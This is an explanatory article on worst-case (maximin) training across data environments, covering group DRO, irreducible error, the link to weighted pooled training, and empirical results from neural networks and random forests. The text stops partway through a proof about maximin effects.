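# Worst-case (maximin) training across environments, and why the hardest environment can dominate it

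## Environments, risk and the worst-case objective

Worst-case training fits a predictive model to data from several sources, such as hospitals, languages or cameras, so that it performs as well as possible in the source where it does worst. Ordinary training aims for good average performance over all the data. The two aims agree when one model is best in every source, but they conflict when improving performance in one source worsens it in another. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have studied the worst-case aim under names including minimax, maximin and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the largest expected loss over a chosen set of possible data distributions. They disagree about how far to trust it. A source can be hard for reasons that no training will change, and it can then determine which model is chosen for all the others.

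An environment is a labelled part of the data with its own distribution. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) describe environments as versions of the data-collection process that differ in time, location, experimental intervention or background conditions. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets divided into environments, including tissue slides from 5 hospitals and wildlife photographs from 323 automatic cameras. Many papers use "domain" when the test data come from environments absent from training, and "group" when the same environments appear in both training and test data.

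Let $f$ be a predictor, $X$ the inputs, $Y$ the label and $\ell$ a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The risk of $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

The risk is the mean squared error under squared loss, and the error rate under a loss of 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one.

Pooled training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), puts all the data together and minimises the average loss per example. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, write the average objective as

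$$\min_f \sum_e n_e R_e(f),$$

where $n_e$ is the number of examples from environment $e$. A hospital that supplies 90% of the slides therefore carries 90% of the weight. The worst-case objective replaces the sum with a maximum:

$$\min_f \max_e R_e(f)$$

Worst-case training scores each candidate predictor by its largest risk in any environment and chooses the predictor with the lowest score. The objective does not weight environments by size. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) writes the same objective as an average within each group followed by a maximum over groups, so a group of 50 examples counts as much as a group of 50,000.

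"Minimax" and "maximin" are interchangeable only when the reward is exactly minus the risk. The environment with the largest risk then has the smallest reward, so minimising the largest risk selects the same predictor as maximising the smallest reward. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, state this equivalence for regression, but their reward is explained variance, the amount by which the model's squared error falls below the error of always predicting zero. The error of always predicting zero differs between environments, so maximising the smallest explained variance and minimising the largest mean squared error can lead to different models.

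A small example shows what the maximum does. Two predictors have these risks in two environments of equal size:

| Predictor | Easy environment | Hard environment | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

A has the lower average risk and B has the lower maximum risk. Moving from A to B lowers the risk by 0.08 in the hard environment and raises it by 0.20 in the easy one. If the figures are error rates for tumour detection at two hospitals, B makes 8 fewer mistakes per hundred patients at one hospital and 20 more at the other. The worst-case objective counts only the 8, because B's risk in the easy environment could be anything up to 0.32 without changing B's score.

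Pooled training can also lead to B, but only if a large majority of the data come from the hard environment. If a share $w$ of the examples comes from there, A's average risk is $0.10 + 0.30w$ and B's is $0.30 + 0.02w$, so B has the lower average risk once $w$ exceeds about 71%.

### Three meanings of "worst"

The maximum has to run over some set of environments, and papers with nearly identical formulas put different sets there.

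The most modest choice is the worst environment seen in training. An algorithm can estimate the risk in each training environment from the available data, and Freni and colleagues set out to minimise the largest of these risks.

Domain generalisation, the study of models that must work in environments absent from training, has the more ambitious goal of minimising risk in the worst unseen environment. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learns to recognise pedestrians in a few cities and must then recognise them in new ones. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) take the maximum over every possible condition, observable or hypothetical, including environments where somebody switches off the Sun. Nobody has data from all of these environments. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey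 and colleagues (2022) point out that the problem is impossible to solve without restrictions on how the environments may differ. Low risk in the worst training environment is therefore evidence about the worst unseen one only to the extent that such a restriction holds.

Experiments also don't usually measure the stated goal. Koh and colleagues note that work on unseen domains typically seeks a low *average* error on the test data, so a reported improvement in domain generalisation may not mean lower error in the worst new hospital or city.

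The worst-group problem in a known population differs in that all the groups are present in training, but their proportions may change at test time. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) study this setting in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They use a method called group DRO, which minimises the largest risk over the known groups. Performance on the worst group is usually the evaluation measure as well as the training objective. In a *WILDS* task that involves classifying land use from satellite images, a model reached 55.3% accuracy on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa, and it is evaluated by the lower figure.

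Even within the worst known group, a model can perform well on the training examples it has already fitted and poorly on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues trained a large neural network on photographs of celebrities using ordinary pooled training. Its accuracy in the worst group was 99.9% on the training photographs and 41.1% on new ones. A training objective based only on the first figure would have left almost no room for improvement.

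Some tasks mix the settings. For example, the satellite images used for testing come from later years, unseen in training, but cover the same regions as the training images.

### Why an environment is hard

An environment can have a high risk for several reasons, and maximin training focuses on the environment with the largest risk whatever the reason. How much the extra training can help depends a good deal on that reason.

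Noisy labels are the simplest case. If the doctors at one hospital often record the wrong diagnosis, every predictor will have a high measured risk there, even one that always diagnoses the patient correctly. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, observe that more noise means higher raw risk, and construct a two-environment case in which minimising the maximum risk puts more weight on the noisy environment. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) extends the point to larger collections, where one very noisy distribution can easily dominate the maximum, so that training gives almost no weight to the others.

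The signal can also be weak when the labels are correct but the inputs carry little information about them. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, give the example of images from bad cameras. The risk on those images will always be higher, so the worst-case objective amounts to optimising for them alone, which yields small gains on them and a massive loss of performance everywhere else. Słowik and Bottou prefer to fix the data collection.

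The bad camera problem also occurs in text. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained language models on a mixture of news and restaurant reviews. News has higher entropy, so even the best possible model predicts it less well. When they applied a worst-case objective to the ordinary loss, training concentrated almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories.

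An environment can be hard because it has too little data, and this may not show during training. Sagawa and colleagues built a set of 4,795 bird photographs in which only 56 show a waterbird against a land background. Even with group DRO and a strong penalty against overfitting, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 percentage points lower on test photographs than on training photographs, compared with 1.0 point lower in the largest group. More examples would help, but giving more weight to the same 56 may only lead the model to memorise them.

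In other cases, the relation between input and label differs between groups. Słowik and Bottou give an example in which the boundary between two classes is different for a majority and a minority, but a linear model has to use a single line for both. Pooled training classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly. Worst-case training moves the line and reaches 83% and 82%, which raises the unweighted average of the two from 77.5% to 82.5%. This is the most favourable case for the worst-case objective, because the minority's high risk comes from the position of the line, which training can change. A related case is a misleading cue, an input feature such as a photograph's background that predicts the label in most of the data but fails in some groups.

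Finally, an environment can look hard only because its loss is on a larger scale. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) reports a case from multilingual speech recognition. The standard loss there, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct transcript. That probability is a sum over the possible alignments of the transcript with the audio, and each alignment contributes a product with one factor for every slice of the recording. Longer recordings multiply more factors below one, so they usually have a lower probability and a higher loss, even if the transcript has fewer mistakes. The Spanish data contained many long recordings, and group DRO gave Spanish a larger weight although the models' accuracy on Spanish was among the best of the languages tested.

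Several causes can affect an environment's risk at once, and a single risk figure does not separate them. Bartelds and colleagues suspect that the languages they study also differ in speakers and acoustics in ways that change the lowest loss any model could reach.

### Irreducible error

That lowest reachable loss is the irreducible error: the part of an environment's risk that no predictor can remove. For squared loss it has a simple form. Freni and colleagues suppose that the label in environment $e$ is $Y = f^e(X) + \varepsilon$, where $f^e(X)$ is the average label for given inputs and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma_e^2$. The risk of any predictor $f$ then splits in two:

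$$R_e(f) = \sigma_e^2 + \mathbb{E}_e\big[(f^e(X) - f(X))^2\big]$$

The first term does not contain $f$, so training can change only the second, the squared distance between the predictor and the best possible one. The loss that Oren and colleagues use for text splits the same way, with the entropy of the topic in place of the noise variance.

Suppose that in the earlier example the irreducible error is 0.05 in the easy environment and 0.30 in the hard one. No predictor can then bring the maximum risk below 0.30, so lowering the easy environment's risk below that level does not improve the objective. Subtracting the irreducible error from each risk leaves the avoidable risk. For predictor A, this is 0.05 in the easy environment and 0.10 in the hard one; for B, it is 0.25 and 0.02. B's avoidable risk is therefore highest in the easy environment, although its total risk is highest in the hard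 one.

Irreducible error depends on the inputs available, so a sharper camera can lower it. It can differ from the lowest risk that a particular class of models can reach, which Agarwal and Zhang subtract from the risk to obtain what they call regret. For example, a linear model may miss part of a curved relation that a more flexible model would capture. The two quantities are equal when the model class contains $f^e$. Neither can be read directly from the data, and Bartelds and colleagues report that irreducible error is difficult to estimate for speech.

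### Two uses of "calibration"

The word "calibration" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. Słowik and Bottou write a modified objective,

$$\min_f \max_e \big(R_e(f) - r_e\big),$$

and call the numbers $r_e$ calibration constants. They set how much risk counts as acceptable in each environment before the comparison begins. Arjovsky and colleagues call the same numbers environment baselines, and "baseline" is the better name because it avoids the clash. Baselines of zero give back the plain worst-case objective. Other values can reverse its verdict: with a baseline of 0.15 for the hard environment and zero for the easy one, predictor A's largest adjusted risk is 0.25 and B's is 0.30, so the choice goes to A.

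In the older sense, a forecaster is well calibrated if predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases given a 70% chance turn out positive. Calibration error is the gap between the two. To measure it, one usually sorts predictions into buckets of similar value, as in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024), and compares prediction with outcome in each bucket.

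With several environments, the gap has to be checked in each one. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 70% fall ill 80% of the time at one hospital and 60% of the time at another of the same size. The pooled data show no error, but each hospital has a gap of 10 points. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) gives the standard counterexample of a classifier that always predicts the overall frequency of the label. Within a single environment, this classifier is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one case from another.

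## The case for minimising the largest risk

People who favour worst-case training often begin with a failure that an average concealed. Sagawa and colleagues used pooled training to fit a network that tells waterbirds from landbirds. In the photographs, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The network's average error was 3%, but its errors in the four groups were far apart:

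| Background | Waterbirds | Landbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 5% | 21% |
| Land | 40% | 0.4% |

The network had learned to rely on the background. Waterbirds on land make up only about 1% of the training photographs, so a 40% error rate in that group adds less than half a percentage point to the average error. But for someone who photographs ducks on land in a park, the network would misclassify 40% of the pictures.

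Each group's share of the data can also change after training. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by the medical tests they have had. The frequency of each combination of tests depends on what doctors ordered when the data was collected, and clinical practice changes. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that frequent or easy problems can dominate the average loss when language models learn to solve problems. It sorts the problems by difficulty and treats each level as a group. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) lists healthcare and recommendation systems among the areas where gaps between groups can do harm.

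Training on pooled data can make a system's poor performance for some users worse over time. Słowik and Bottou describe voice assistants that recognise some accents poorly. Speakers with those accents stop using the product and supply less data, so the next round of pooled training gives them even less weight.

Defenders of the worst-case objective respond that training should not rely on each environment's share. If nobody knows which mix of environments a model will be used in, they argue, the model should have the lowest possible risk under the least favourable mix.

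### Distributionally robust optimisation

This argument is a special case of DRO. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place DRO between two older methods. Stochastic programming assumes a known probability distribution and minimises the expected loss under it, and pooled training follows the same principle. Robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973, drops probabilities and prepares for the worst single outcome in a set, which can make its decisions too cautious to be practical. DRO keeps the probabilities but treats the distribution itself as uncertain:

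$$\min_f \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of distributions that the model should be ready for, and much depends on how we choose it. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied a newsvendor who must decide how many papers to stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. $\mathcal{Q}$ then contains every distribution with that mean and variance. This set is easy to write down, but very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so it includes implausible ones that past sales would rule out.

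Later researchers defined $\mathcal{Q}$ as a ball, meaning all distributions within a chosen distance of the observed data. Divergences, one family of distances, compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. A ball that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a finite dataset contains only reweighted versions of that dataset, with the same photographs in different proportions. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. A Wasserstein ball therefore also includes datasets in which the photographs themselves have changed slightly. The radius of the ball sets the degree of caution. Kuhn and colleagues note that if the radius shrinks to zero as more data arrive, the problem goes back to minimising the ordinary expected loss.

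A ball wide enough to cover a realistic shift may also cover many unrealistic ones, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that preparing for these makes a model too pessimistic. Group DRO instead uses the known environments to decide which shifts are plausible. Its set contains every mixture of them:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{\sum_e q_e P_e \;:\; q_e \ge 0,\ \sum_e q_e = 1\Big\}$$

The environment weights $q_e$ can take any values from zero to one, so the set allows very large shifts, but only in the proportions of the environments. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) combine the two constructions in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*. They put a Wasserstein ball around each environment and allow all mixtures of the distributions in these balls, because both a hospital's patients and its share of the data can change.

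Kuhn and colleagues also connect DRO with a theory of choice. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, people choose to bet on either an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or one with an unknown proportion. Many prefer the known urn even when the unknown one may offer equal or better odds. Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility (1989) accounts for this preference by assuming that people rank each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of possible probabilities. DRO ranks models in the same way. This shows that the rule describes a common attitude to unknown probabilities, but not whether a hospital should adopt that attitude when it chooses a model.

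### What the guarantee covers

There are infinitely many mixtures of two or more environments, but a worst one always consists of a single environment. The expected loss under a mixture is the weighted average of the environments' risks. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and it equals that number when all the weight falls there. Hence

$$\max_{q} \sum_e q_e R_e(f) = \max_e R_e(f)$$

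The model that minimises the largest environment risk therefore also minimises the largest risk over all mixtures.

A small example shows what this protection costs. Suppose a model has to predict the same number $\theta$ for every patient, and the loss is squared error. At a large hospital, which supplies 80% of the data, the true value is always 0. At a small hospital it averages 1, with a noise variance of 0.2. The risks are

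$$R_{\text{large}}(\theta) = \theta^2, \qquad R_{\text{small}}(\theta) = (1-\theta)^2 + 0.2$$

Pooled training gives $\theta = 0.2$, with a risk of 0.04 at the large hospital and 0.84 at the small one. Worst-case training gives $\theta = 0.6$, with a risk of 0.36 at both. If the small hospital's share of future patients is $w$, the pooled model's average risk is $0.04 + 0.80w$, while the worst-case model's is 0.36 for every $w$. At the present share of 20%, worst-case training adds 0.16 to the average risk in exchange for protection against a large rise in that share. Its average risk is lower than the pooled model's only if the share rises above 40%.

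The guarantee applies only to mixtures of the training hospitals. At a third hospital where the true value averages 2, the model with $\theta = 0.6$ has a risk of at least 1.96. If the average at the small hospital rises from 1 to 1.5, the model's risk there increases from 0.36 to 1.01.

Freni and colleagues extend the bound to new environments in which the average label for given inputs is a weighted average of the corresponding values in the training environments. For squared error, they prove that the bound holds there if all environments have the same input distribution and noise variance. If the noise variance differs, the bound can fail, because noisier labels at a new hospital raise the risk there.

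The argument also requires the risk to be an average over examples. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) points out that a loss defined as a ratio of two expectations is not linear in the mixture, so the usual proof does not apply to it. With measures of ranking, the guarantee itself can fail. Suppose a model scores every ill patient above every healthy one within each of two hospitals, but all its scores at the first are higher than any at the second. In the combined data, healthy patients from the first hospital rank above ill patients from the second.

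### The group DRO algorithm

Writing the objective with explicit weights suggests a way to solve it:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_e q_e R_e(\theta)$$

Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, treat this as a game. One player chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the weighted risk, and the other chooses the weights to raise it. In group DRO the two players alternate, and each update has three steps:

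1. Multiply each environment's weight by the exponential of a step size times its risk: $q'_e = q_e \exp(\eta_q R_e(\theta))$.
2. Divide the results by their total, so that the weights again sum to one.
3. Take a gradient step on the weighted risk: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_e q_e \nabla R_e(\theta)$.

Only differences in risk affect the weights, because adding the same constant to every risk multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which step 2 removes.

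In the hospital example, let $\theta$ start at the pooled solution of 0.2, with equal weights and step sizes $\eta_q = 1$ and $\eta_\theta = 0.25$. The risks are 0.04 and 0.84, and their exponentials are 1.041 and 2.316. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.520 and 1.158, and dividing by the total gives weights of 0.310 for the large hospital and 0.690 for the small one. The slope of the weighted risk is $0.310 \times 0.4 - 0.690 \times 1.6 = -0.98$, so the gradient step raises $\theta$ by 0.245. The first three updates are:

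| Update | $\theta$ before | Risk, large | Risk, small | Weight, large | Weight, small | $\theta$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.840 | 0.310 | 0.690 | 0.445 |
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.198 | 0.508 | 0.248 | 0.752 | 0.599 |
| 3 | 0.599 | 0.358 | 0.361 | 0.247 | 0.753 | 0.676 |

After two updates $\theta$ has almost reached the solution of 0.6, but the small hospital's weight is still too large, so the third update overshoots. The large hospital now has the higher risk, and its weight starts to recover. The swings get smaller, and from the eighth update onwards $\theta$ stays within 0.02 of 0.6. The weights settle at 0.4 and 0.6. If the small hospital had kept the higher risk at every value of $\theta$, its weight would have kept growing towards one.

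For large datasets, Sagawa and colleagues apply these steps to small random batches, which adds less than 5% to the training time. An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues switched to the group with the highest current loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Changing the weights gradually is steadier and allows a proof of convergence when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped in the parameters). The proof applies to the average of $\theta$ over all updates, which smooths out swings like those in the example. The expected gap between the worst-case risk of this average and the lowest achievable worst-case risk shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates, so halving the gap takes four times as many updates.

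Soma and colleagues changed how the algorithm samples environments and estimates gradients. With $m$ environments, their bound guarantees the same accuracy with roughly $1/m$ as many samples. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on their best rate by more than a constant factor. But they accept that plain group DRO can be too pessimistic when a few outlier environments dominate the maximum, so they offer a version that caps the weight of any one environment.

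### Worst-case training as a choice of weights

The weights of 0.4 and 0.6 have a further meaning. If 60% of the training data came from the small hospital, pooled training would choose $\theta = 0.6$ as well. This equivalence holds generally for convex losses, and a standard device from optimisation shows why. Introduce an extra number $t$, called a slack variable, and rewrite the worst-case problem as

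$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_e(\theta) \le t \ \text{ for every } e$$

The smallest $t$ that satisfies all the constraints is the largest risk, so the problem has not changed. Now attach a multiplier $\lambda_e \ge 0$ to each constraint and combine everything in one function, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\theta, t, \lambda) = t + \sum_e \lambda_e \big(R_e(\theta) - t\big)$$

At the solution, the derivatives with respect to $t$ and $\theta$ are both zero:

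$$1 - \sum_e \lambda_e = 0, \qquad \sum_e \lambda_e \nabla R_e(\theta) = 0$$

The first equation requires the multipliers to sum to one, so they are environment weights. The second requires $\theta$ to be a stationary point of the average risk under those weights, meaning that the slope there is zero. With convex losses every stationary point is a minimum, so weighted pooled training could have found the same solution. A final condition, $\lambda_e (R_e(\theta) - t) = 0$, gives zero weight to every environment whose risk is below the maximum. In the hospital example, the slopes at $\theta = 0.6$ are 1.2 and −0.8, which cancel under weights of 0.4 and 0.6 because $0.4 \times 1.2 = 0.6 \times 0.8$.

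Often only a few environments need any weight. Freni and colleagues show that when a fitting step sets two parameters, one can always choose the multipliers so that at most three environments have positive weight, even if there are hundreds. In general, the limit is the number of fitted parameters plus one, so it hardly restricts a neural network with millions of them.

Słowik and Bottou extend the result to nonconvex losses, such as those of neural networks. If no weighted average of the environments' gradients is zero at some $\theta$, then there is a direction in which every risk falls. A small step in that direction lowers the largest risk, so $\theta$ is not a local minimum of the worst-case objective. Every local minimum is therefore a stationary point of some weighted average of the risks.

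They also prove a converse. Any local minimum of a weighted average of the risks is also a local minimum of the largest risk minus baseline, if each environment's baseline is its risk at that point. Otherwise, some nearby point would lower every environment's risk, and therefore the average. Pooled training in the hospital example is thus worst-case training with baselines of 0.04 and 0.84. Someone who deploys the pooled model in effect treats a risk of 0.84 at the small hospital as normal.

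Without convexity, however, the two directions do not match exactly. A stationary point can also be the top of a hill, and Słowik and Bottou give an example with two risks,

$$R_1(w) = \tanh(1+w) + \epsilon w^2, \qquad R_2(w) = \tanh(1-w) + \epsilon w^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is a very small positive number. The larger of the two is lowest at $w = 0$, where they are equal. Their average is also flat at that point, but it has a local maximum there, so training on an equal mixture would move away from the worst-case solution. Sagawa and colleagues construct another case, in which the worst-case solution has a largest loss of 0.6 and every choice of weights leads to a largest loss of 1.0.

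Słowik and Bottou doubt that this matters much in practice. Large networks tend to train through regions with little downward curvature, and algorithms like group DRO would not find such hilltop solutions anyway. They conclude that running one of these algorithms differs little from minimising the average risk on a well-chosen mixture.

For defenders of the worst-case objective, the practical difficulty is choosing that mixture. The right weights depend on the solution, so setting them in advance requires solving the worst-case problem first. DoReMi, a 2023 system described in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), therefore runs group DRO on a small language model and uses the resulting weights to set the mixture of pre-training data.

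### Evidence from neural networks

The experiments that Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019 made group DRO a standard method for neural networks. They used three datasets, each with a misleading cue: the set of bird photographs, CelebA and MultiNLI. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The label is whether the hair is blond or dark, the cue is gender, and the smallest of the four groups consists of 1,387 blond men. MultiNLI has 206,175 sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a cue for contradiction, because the people paid to write the sentences often used them to create contradictions. The smallest of the six groups consists of 1,521 pairs in which the first sentence implies the second despite such a word.

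With standard settings and training to convergence, group DRO at first improved little on pooled training. Worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both methods on CelebA, and 66.4% with group DRO against 65.7% with pooled training on MultiNLI. The gain was larger on the bird photographs, at 76.9% against 60.0%. The networks had already fitted almost every training example in every group, so almost no training loss remained for the group weights to multiply.

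The method began to work when Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. They either increased the usual penalty on large parameters by a factor of 1,000 or more, or ended training early, after a single pass through the data for the image networks. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs was 84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for pooled training. That gap flatters group DRO, because the penalty itself had brought pooled training down from 60.0%. In a fairer comparison, each method used whichever settings gave the best results on separate validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets:

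| Dataset | Pooled training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points over pooled training and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The middle column shows how much of the gain came from drawing examples from each group equally often. On the two image datasets, equal sampling achieved more than 85% of the gain, so most of the improvement there came from giving small groups more weight, and relatively little from minimising the maximum. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did worse than pooled training, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group, and the adaptive weights made a real difference there.

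Sagawa and colleagues then corrected for the heavier overfitting in small groups by adding a term to each group's training loss before taking the maximum:

$$\min_\theta \max_e \Big\{ \hat{R}_e(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_e}} \Big\}$$

Here $\hat{R}_e$ is the average training loss in group $e$, $n_e$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant chosen on validation data. With $C = 2$, the correction adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 photographs and 0.03 to that of a group of 3,500, so the small group can have the largest adjusted loss even when its training loss is lower. With the strong penalty, the correction raised worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. Too large a constant overcompensates, and at $C = 4$ the small bird groups improved at the expense of the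 larger ones.

All of these results depend on knowing the cue in advance, since the groups are built from it. The groups can be somewhat imprecise, though. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with the related attribute of wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the groups were exact and 37.8% for pooled training. The bird experiments also used validation data with far more photographs from the rare groups than a random sample would contain, which makes good settings easier to find. Group DRO did less well in later benchmark comparisons on a wider range of data.

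### Evidence from random forests

Worst-case training can be applied to models other than neural networks. Freni and colleagues, in work first released in December 2025 and revised in 2026, adapted random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree divides the inputs into regions called leaves and predicts one number per leaf, normally the average label of the training examples there. The adapted method grows the trees as usual, then recalculates all the leaf values in each tree together to minimise the largest mean squared error in any environment. With the leaves fixed, this problem is convex, and Freni and colleagues solve it using the slack-variable form above.

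Their main simulation has three environments of equal size with one input, drawn evenly from −4 to 4. The label follows a line that can change slope at zero. For positive inputs the slope is 4 in one environment and 0.5 and 1 in the others, while for negative inputs it is −0.5 in the first environment and 3 and 2.5 in the others. The noise is the same everywhere. The results are averages over 20 runs:

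| Method | Largest error | Pooled error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 24.88 | 12.82 |
| Worst-case forest | 16.75 | 13.65 |
| Best possible for the largest error | 16.58 | 13.92 |

The largest error fell by a third, close to the best possible result, while the pooled error rose by 6%. The conditions suit the method well. The three environments differ in the relation between input and label, which retraining can take into account, but not in noise. The new data also came from these same environments, where the guarantee applies. In another simulation, with five statistically identical environments, the worst-case forest performed about as well as the ordinary one.

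The forests can fail in a similar way to the networks that Sagawa and colleagues studied. As the leaves get smaller, the forests lose their advantage over an ordinary forest. When each leaf holds a single training example, its value already equals that example's label, so the training error is zero in every environment and the recalculation changes nothing.

A test on Californian house prices was harder, because the test counties were absent from training. The data cover 20,640 small areas from the 1990 census, and the task is to predict the median house value from six features such as income and the age of the houses. Freni and colleagues divided the 25 largest counties into five regional sets, trained on 20 counties at a time and recorded the largest error among the five held out:

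| Held-out set | Ordinary forest | Neural group DRO | Worst-case forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.269 | 1.351 | 1.180 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.919 | 0.653 |
| III | 0.765 | 1.005 | 0.586 |
| IV | 0.785 | 1.366 | 0.758 |
| V | 0.508 | 0.768 | 0.490 |

The worst-case forest had the lowest error in four of the five sets, and its advantage over the ordinary forest was statistically significant in three of them. Its error was 23% lower than the ordinary forest's in set III and between 3% and 7% lower in three other sets, but 24% higher in set II. Freni and colleagues suggest that the counties in set II are easy to predict, so a model that concentrates on difficult counties helps less there. When they drew 200 random sets of five test counties, the worst-case forast had the lower maximum error in 126 of them, which is more than chance would explain, but the ordinary forest did at least as well in the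 other 74.

No theorem guaranteed an improvement here, because a new county may not be a mixture of the old ones. The results suggest that training for the hardest known counties often helps with the hardest new one too, at least for house prices within one state.

Neural group DRO did worse than the ordinary forest in all five sets, although it used the same objective as the worst-case forest. The comparison did not include a neural network with pooled training, so it cannot show whether the objective or the network caused the worse results. The worst-case forest did well with the same objective, which suggests that the network was the cause.

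## The case for keeping only effects common to all environments

Group DRO and the worst-case forest compare environments by the size of a model's errors. Meinshausen and Bühlmann instead compare them by how much the model improves on making no prediction. To do well by this measure in every environment, a model must rely on relations that hold in all of them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann call the coefficients of the best such linear model the maximin effects.

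One example uses ten years of minute-by-minute prices for 12 financial futures to predict the next minute's change in the euro–dollar rate. An ordinary regression with 60 coefficients, fitted to more than half a million observations, predicted well at the start of the training period, but grew less accurate later in the period and did much worse on later data. The maximin method split the training period into three equal blocks and chose the coefficients whose performance in their worst block was best. Its forecasts were more evenly accurate across the training period and remained accurate on the later data.

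### Explained variance as the reward

In the model, the label depends on the inputs through coefficients $b_e$ that differ between environments:

$$Y = X^\top b_e + \varepsilon$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the inputs, and the inputs have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ everywhere. The label has mean zero, so predicting zero means giving every patient the average value. For any candidate coefficients $\beta$, the explained variance, or improvement on predicting zero, is

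$$V_e(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_e[Y^2] - \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - X^\top\beta)^2\big]$$

Under the model, the first term equals $b_e^\top\Sigma b_e$ plus the noise variance, and the second equals $(b_e-\beta)^\top\Sigma(b_e-\beta)$ plus the same noise variance. The noise cancels, which leaves

$$V_e(\beta) = 2\beta^\top\Sigma b_e - \beta^\top\Sigma\beta$$

A negative $V_e(\beta)$ means the model does worse in environment $e$ than predicting zero. The maximin effect is the $\beta$ that maximizes the smallest $V_e(\beta)$ across environments.

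The negative of this reward is a loss, $\mathbb{E}[(Y-f(X))^2] - \mathbb{E}[Y^2]$, which Freni and colleagues call the negative reward and apply to predictors of any form. Using it in worst-case training means subtracting a baseline of $\mathbb{E}_e[Y^2]$ from the squared error in each environment. Baselines affect the choice of predictor only in worst-case training, because subtracting constants from an average loss does not change which predictor minimizes it.

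Noisy labels alone cannot make an environment the worst one, because the noise cancels. Freni and colleagues give a guarantee for new environments whose average label is a weighted average of the training environments' average labels. They show that when the noise cancels, this guarantee no longer requires all environments to be equally noisy, though it still requires them to have the same input distribution.

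### The point nearest to the origin

Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that, if each environment's coefficients are treated as a point, the maximin effect is the point nearest to the origin in the convex hull of these points. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of the points. It is a line segment for two environments and usually a triangle for three.

The proof is short when the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance one, so that $V_e(\beta) = 2\beta\cdot b_e - \lVert\beta\rVert^2$. Let $h$ be the nearest point. For a fixed $\beta$, the explained variance is linear in $b_e$, so its smallest value over the environments is also its smallest value over the whole hull. That value cannot exceed the value at $h$:

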